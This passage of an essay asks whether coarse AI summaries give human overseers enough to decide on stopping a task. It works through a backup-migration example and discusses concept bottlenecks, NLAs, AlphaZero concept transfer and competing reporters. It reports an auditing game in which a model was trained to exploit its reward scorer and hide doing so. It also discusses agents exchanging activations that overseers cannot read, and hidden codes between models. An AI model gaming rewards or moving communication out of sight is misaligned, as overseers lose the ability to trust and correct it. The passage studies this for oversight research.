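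NLA explanations recover 60–80% of the variance, while the J-space accounts for less than 10%. The J-space figure counts only the variance captured by adding up a few fixed directions, whereas the NLA figure comes from a reconstructor, a large network that can infer much more from a text. It can infer grammar and style, for example, even when the explanation doesn't describe them. How much a summary leaves out therefore depends on the reader, and neither figure comes from a human reader.

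### Predicting only from named concepts

A *concept bottleneck model* is designed to make predictions using only information that people can read. One part of the model assigns a value, based on the input, to each concept on a list that people have written, such as "on schedule" or "restore test passed". A second part makes the prediction from those values alone. If the concepts mean what their names suggest, a person can see everything the prediction depends on.

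The list may be too short for the task, and a *completeness score* measures how much this costs. It compares the accuracy that a predictor can reach from the concepts with the accuracy of an unrestricted model, after subtracting what random guessing would achieve:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{A_{\text{concepts}}-A_{\text{guess}}}{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{guess}}}.$$

If the concepts give 91% accuracy, the full model 95% and guessing 50%, completeness is 41/45, or about 0.91. Like the reconstruction score, this is an average over cases, so the four points of lost accuracy could all come from nights when the backups are corrupted.

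A high completeness score can also overstate how much the list tells a human reader because of *leakage*, which occurs when concept values carry information that their names don't. If designers train both parts of the model together, the first part might learn to give "on schedule" a value of 0.91 when the backups are sound and 0.93 when they are corrupted. The second part can use the difference to predict trouble, while a person reads both values as "very probably on schedule". Designers can test for leakage by rounding every value to yes or no and measuring how much accuracy falls. But rounding also removes legitimate information about uncertainty, so not all of the fall is due to leakage.

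NLAs can leak in a similar way if the verbalizer and reconstructor develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes worsened reconstruction only slightly. Denamganaï likewise found that rewording an explanation did only 2.1% as much damage as replacing it with one from another conversation.

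These tests would detect a code that depends on particular words, but not one that works through false meanings. If an explanation names the wrong king from the right dynasty, its French translation names the same wrong king, and the reconstructor can still infer the dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence of this when they deleted false claims one at a time. Deleting a false claim related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one.

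### When agents exchange activations instead of text

Interlat, a system introduced in 2025, lets one language-model agent send its final-layer activations to another instead of text. Agents using it did better on the test tasks than agents trained to exchange written reasoning, which suggests that the activations gave the receiving agent something useful that the written messages didn't.

The gap doesn't measure the limits of language, because the sender might have written a better message and some of the gain may come from the receiver's special training in reading activations. The gap also doesn't show that the text left out something a human overseer needed. The extra information could be a detail of how to carry out the next step, which affects whether the receiver succeeds but not whether anyone should stop it. A human overseer also can't read the activations, so replacing the text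 with them would leave her worse off.

### Would a reader make the same decision?

None of these measures tests whether a person would make the same decision from the summary as from the full record. Hsu and Tan came close in 2021 with what they called *decision-focused summarization*. They had a model predict a restaurant's future rating from its first ten reviews, then selected sentences from those reviews that led the model to a similar prediction. People also used summaries to guess which of two restaurants would later have the higher rating, and they beat chance only with summaries from this method. For a shutdown decision, such a method would need a model that already decides well from the full record, and the summary would leave out any danger that model overlooked.

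The nearest test for NLAs is an auditing game. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor then had to find the motive behind the model's odd behaviour, such as putting chocolate in recipes. According to Anthropic, the auditor, without access to the training data, succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one. When the NLA was trained on a later layer, its explanations mentioned particular habits of the model but never the motive that connected them. The game shows that the explanations can help a reader reach a correct conclusion. However, the reader was an AI, it usually failed even with the NLA, and it had to make a diagnosis rather than decide whether to let something continue.

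A direct test would give some people the summary and others the full record of the same runs, then ask both groups whether each run should continue. Xu and colleagues compared reports with full records, but only for answering questions. The original server job, where corrupted backups count as a loss of 100, shows why counting how often the two groups agree would not be enough.

| What the reader does | Agreement with someone who sees the state | Expected payoff |
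|---|---|---|
| Always continues | 90% | −0.8 |
| Uses "on track" / "delayed" | 65% | 1.0 |
| Uses "harmless" / "damaging" | 100% | 7.2 |

The reader who always continues the job makes the same choice as the fully informed person on nine nights out of ten, but does worse than someone who always stops it. The reader who sees "on track" or "delayed" matches the informed person's choice far less often but earns more. The test therefore has to weight each disagreement by the loss it causes.

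The sample of runs also has to include dangerous ones. If a danger occurs in one run in a thousand, researchers would need about 3,000 randomly chosen runs for a 95% chance of including it at least once. They would do better to add dangerous runs on purpose and then weight the results by how often such runs occur in practice.

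## What can the human do when a summary may be too coarse?

A manager who reads "on track" and knows that the phrase can cover corrupted backups can ask whether the backups are sound before deciding. In the four-state server example, this question is worth 5, averaged over all nights, because a truthful answer lets her avoid the harm from corrupted backups. If the job is delayed, asking whether there is damage is worth only 1.2, which is the gain she would otherwise miss when the delay is harmless.

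Counting only the nights when she asks, the first question is worth 7.7 and the second 3.4, so a follow-up question is more valuable after the reassuring message than after the worrying one. She should ask whenever the question is worth more than the time and attention it takes to get an answer. A further question is useful only if its answer could still change her decision. If she would stop the job over a single corrupted file, learning how many there are doesn't help her tonight.

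Overman and Bayati's model of oversight accounts for the burden of asking. In their main experiment, two language models played the AI and the human on simulated tasks with unclear instructions, where the AI might, for example, give the wrong guests access to a smart lock. The models learned to ask and to oversee at risky points and seldom intervened elsewhere. But the researchers had built a penalty for safety violations into the reward, so someone had already decided what counted as a danger.

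A manager who has never heard of silent corruption lacks that help. She would see no value in the answer and so has no reason to ask the question, although she would benefit from it more than a manager who knows the danger. If corruption causes a loss of 1,000, the answer would be worth 50 to her on average, but only 6 to the manager who knows the danger.

She could instead make an open request, such as "Tell me anything that would change my decision." She then doesn't have to name the danger, but the AI has to model her values. Suppose the backups are corrupted and the AI is 90% sure that its reader is the analyst, who doesn't mind. If it mentions only what will probably change the reader's decision, it leaves the corruption out. It does better to weigh the stakes, because a 10% chance of saving the manager 100 gives the extra sentence an expected value of 10.

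To answer this request, the AI needs to know less about the human than it would to make a recommendation, because it only has to recognise that a fact might matter to her. The request fails if the AI gives no weight to the possibility that she cares about backups. It also fails if the AI thinks that almost anything might matter to her, because then it will send her most of the log.

### Choosing without an answer

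Sometimes the human has to decide before anyone can answer. She can then continue, stop or pause the job. Suppose pausing reduces the value of the outcome by 1 but gives her time to find out whether continuing is worthwhile.

| Choice | Average when on track | Worst case when on track | Average when delayed | Worst case when delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | +1.5 | −100 | −5.1 | −60 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
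| Pause, check, then decide | +8.2 | −1 | +2.4 | −1 |

If she goes by the average, she pauses in both cases. If she can't pause, she continues when the job is on track and stops when it is delayed. If she goes by the worst case, she always stops. She rejects even the pause, because she could lose 1 by pausing and gain nothing.

Another cautious rule, minimax regret, compares choices by how far each could fall short of the best one. On an on-track night, continuing could fall short by 100, stopping by 10, and pausing by at most 1. Unlike the worst-case rule, this one includes the gain she misses by stopping a sound job.

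A common objection to worst-case reasoning is that it always leads to stopping, because every coarse description covers some state that somebody can imagine ending in disaster. But if the human applies the same reasoning to stopping, it may not even lead to that, because stopping could also end in disaster. For example, the old server might fail tomorrow because the move never finished.

The human could ignore states that are too improbable, such as those with a probability below 1%, but which states she ignores would then depend on how finely she divides the possibilities. Corruption occurs on 7.7% of on-track nights, so she considers it. If she instead lists ten equally likely kinds of corruption separately, each has a probability of 0.77% and she ignores them all.

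Setting limits on the total risk is safer. With a gain of 10 and a loss of 100, continuing gives a net gain on average as long as the risk of corruption is below one in eleven, or about 9%. If the human is confident that the risk is at most 8%, she can continue even on her most pessimistic estimate. If she thinks it could be 15%, she should stop. The limits let a cautious human continue in some cases, but she needs evidence for them.

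Needless shutdowns lose a lot of value in this example. If she always stops the job, she is wrong nine nights out of ten. If she stops it only when she reads "delayed", six out of seven shutdowns are still needless. Pausing every night brings in 6.2 of the possible 7.2, so being able to pause with little loss matters more here than the choice between decision rules.

A pause is useful only if the manager learns something from it. If she just waits and then resumes, she has delayed the job for no benefit. Pausing an on-track job is better than continuing it as long as the check finds the corruption more than 13% of the time. A manager who lacks the concept could use the pause to call a specialist, who might find the corruption.

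The loss from a pause may also be greater than 1. If half the files are on the new server, for example, staff may start editing two versions of the same document. Once the loss from a pause exceeds 7.7, letting an on-track job continue is better on average. In such cases, the manager may be able to restrict the AI instead of stopping it. In Overman and Bayati's model, the overseer can replace the agent's proposed action with another. The manager could let the AI copy files but not delete the originals. However, the overseer in that model can step in only if the agent has asked, so this option is unavailable if the agent doesn't recognise that it needs help.

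### Can people learn an AI's concepts?

The manager could also learn the missing concept before the night she needs it. An experiment with chess champions suggests that people can learn concepts that an AI developed on its own. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that many human chess concepts can still be read from its network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't have.

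AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues searched its activations for directions along which the continuation it chose scored higher than the ones it rejected, and treated each direction as a candidate concept. To test whether a candidate was teachable, they took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving that concept, trained it on some of the positions and tested it on others. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games didn't represent them better than human games did.

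Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

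Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this a standard error of 0.12, but results this uneven across 13 concepts imply at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report. The study also had no comparison group, and the players may have improved partly because they learned in the first round to look for strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this but think such experienced players are less susceptible to it. They call the study a proof of concept.

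Much of this doesn't carry over to a hurried shutdown decision. The participants were among the best players in the world, they could study each puzzle at length, and they worked only on concepts that had passed the teaching test. They still missed more than half of the final puzzles. A manager would have to learn in advance, from past or simulated incidents, and a new kind of danger may have no past incidents.

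The scoring is a bigger problem, because an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. That is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero plays better than any person and there is no dispute about what counts as winning. But if training taught the manager to give the AI's answers, she would no longer provide the independent judgement that makes her worth waiting for. She needs to learn to recognise corrupted backups and then decide for herself how much they matter.

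Even a half-learned concept can help her do that. Suppose she learns to spot corruption half the time and wrongly suspects it on a tenth of sound nights. For on-track nights, she avoids 2.5 of the harm and gives up 0.6 of the gains, a net benefit of 1.9. The same accuracy on delayed nights would gain her nothing, because she would still do best to stop the job every time.

### New words for machine concepts

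The grandmasters learned the concepts from examples alone, without names. A manager who reads summaries also needs a name for each concept, or the AI can't put it in its report. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and AI systems should create new words for concepts that only one side has. A good word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative, and the learner has to be able to understand it.

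They also think new words protect people from assuming too much. If researchers find part of a network that responds to positive and negative reviews and call it "sentiment", they may assume that it matches the human idea. An unfamiliar name reminds them that it probably doesn't. A manager could likewise be misled into assuming that an AI's category of "sound" backups matches the manager's own.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in existing words may express whatever a new word would, but they argue that people can't easily reuse such a description or combine it with other words. For a single shutdown decision, existing words seem enough to me, because one clear paragraph may do as well as a new word. A new word is more useful in a report that the manager reads every night.

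Later experiments tested whether a language model, rather than a person, can learn a new word. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues added a word to the small model Gemma-3-4B-IT and trained only the numbers that represent it. The training examples showed behaviour such as flattery or very short answers. The researchers then asked the model what the word meant and used its description in place of the word.

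| What the request contained | Share of the target change in behaviour |
|---|---|
| The new word | 92% |
| The model's own description of it | 83% |
| The first one-word synonym the model gave | 25% |

These are averages over seven kinds of behaviour, and the results varied widely between them. A word that made the model use "like" very often produced the full effect, but the model's description of that word produced only 32% of it. The description therefore left out some of what the model had learned.

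The model offered "lack" as a synonym for a new word that produced one-sentence answers, a choice that would puzzle a person. Yet when the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, also gave much shorter answers. So a word can work between AI systems without having the meaning a human would expect. To find out whether the manager understands a new word, someone has to test her, for example by asking her to use it to sort past nights.

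### A second reporter

A new word helps only if someone uses it when it matters. Suppose the contractor, who can withhold the backup test result but not forge it, now has a rival with the same result who earns a fee if the job stops. The contractor will show the manager the result if the backups are sound, and the rival will show it if they are corrupted. The manager no longer has to draw conclusions from silence. She also doesn't have to know about silent corruption beforehand, because the rival has a reason to explain it.

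*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies when this kind of competition works. A decision maker may not need a second party if she reasons well about strategy, knows which facts to ask about, and knows what the parties want. If she lacks this knowledge or skill, competition is generally not enough, but it can reduce or remove her need for them if the parties' interests are opposed enough or if she is trying to advance the parties' own welfare. In other settings she needs both competition and scepticism. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's restatement of the central condition, the whole truth comes out if, in every state, some party wants that state known.

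Two copies of the same AI may not meet this condition even if their designers reward them for opposite outcomes, because both may miss the corruption and then neither can report it. The condition also fails if both copies gain when the job continues.

A hurried manager may have time to hear only one side. Montanari and Nunnari (2024), in *Audi Alteram Partem*, consider two sources with opposite biases, each of which reports the truth if it knows it and otherwise reports whatever it favours. They find that a rational person does better with the source that leans towards what she already believes, unless the other is sufficiently more reliable. In a shutdown decision, the stakes matter too. If each reporter knows the truth about the backups half the time, their reports on on-track nights have these values:

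| Cost of corrupted backups | Hear only the contractor | Hear only the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 3.0 |

When corruption costs 100, she would continue if she had no advice, so she gains more from the contractor, who warns of corruption only if he knows about it. When it costs 1,000, she would stop if she had no advice. The contractor's report of "sound" is then too unreliable to change her mind, but the rival's is conclusive because he says "sound" only when he knows it is true.

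All of this assumes that the reporters can express what they know. If the only words available are "on track" and "delayed", two truthful reporters must say the same thing on a night with corrupted backups, so the second report adds nothing. If "harmless" and "damaging" are also available but the contractor mentions only the timing, the rival can supply the missing word and raise the human's expected payoff from 1.0 to 7.2. Competition can therefore make the summary only as fine as the shared vocabulary allows.

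The rival's decision to object could serve as an extra word. Suppose he loses a deposit if he objects and a later check shows that stopping was needless. If the deposit is large enough, he objects only when he knows that continuing would do harm, and the manager can act on his objection without understanding the reason. Someone must be able to find out afterwards who was right. The rival must also know what counts as harm to her, and a bare recommendation has the same difficulty.

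The rival may be able to show her the danger instead of describing it. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, found that surprisingly little proof is needed if the decision maker knows that the speakers have conflicting preferences. For example, one file that fails to open is enough to disprove the claim that she can restore them all. Showing her the danger also helps when the vocabulary is too limited to describe it, because she can see a contract come back as blank pages without having a word for silent corruption. But the rival needs something he can show her before the damage is done, and a command set to delete the archive next month may have no visible effect tonight.
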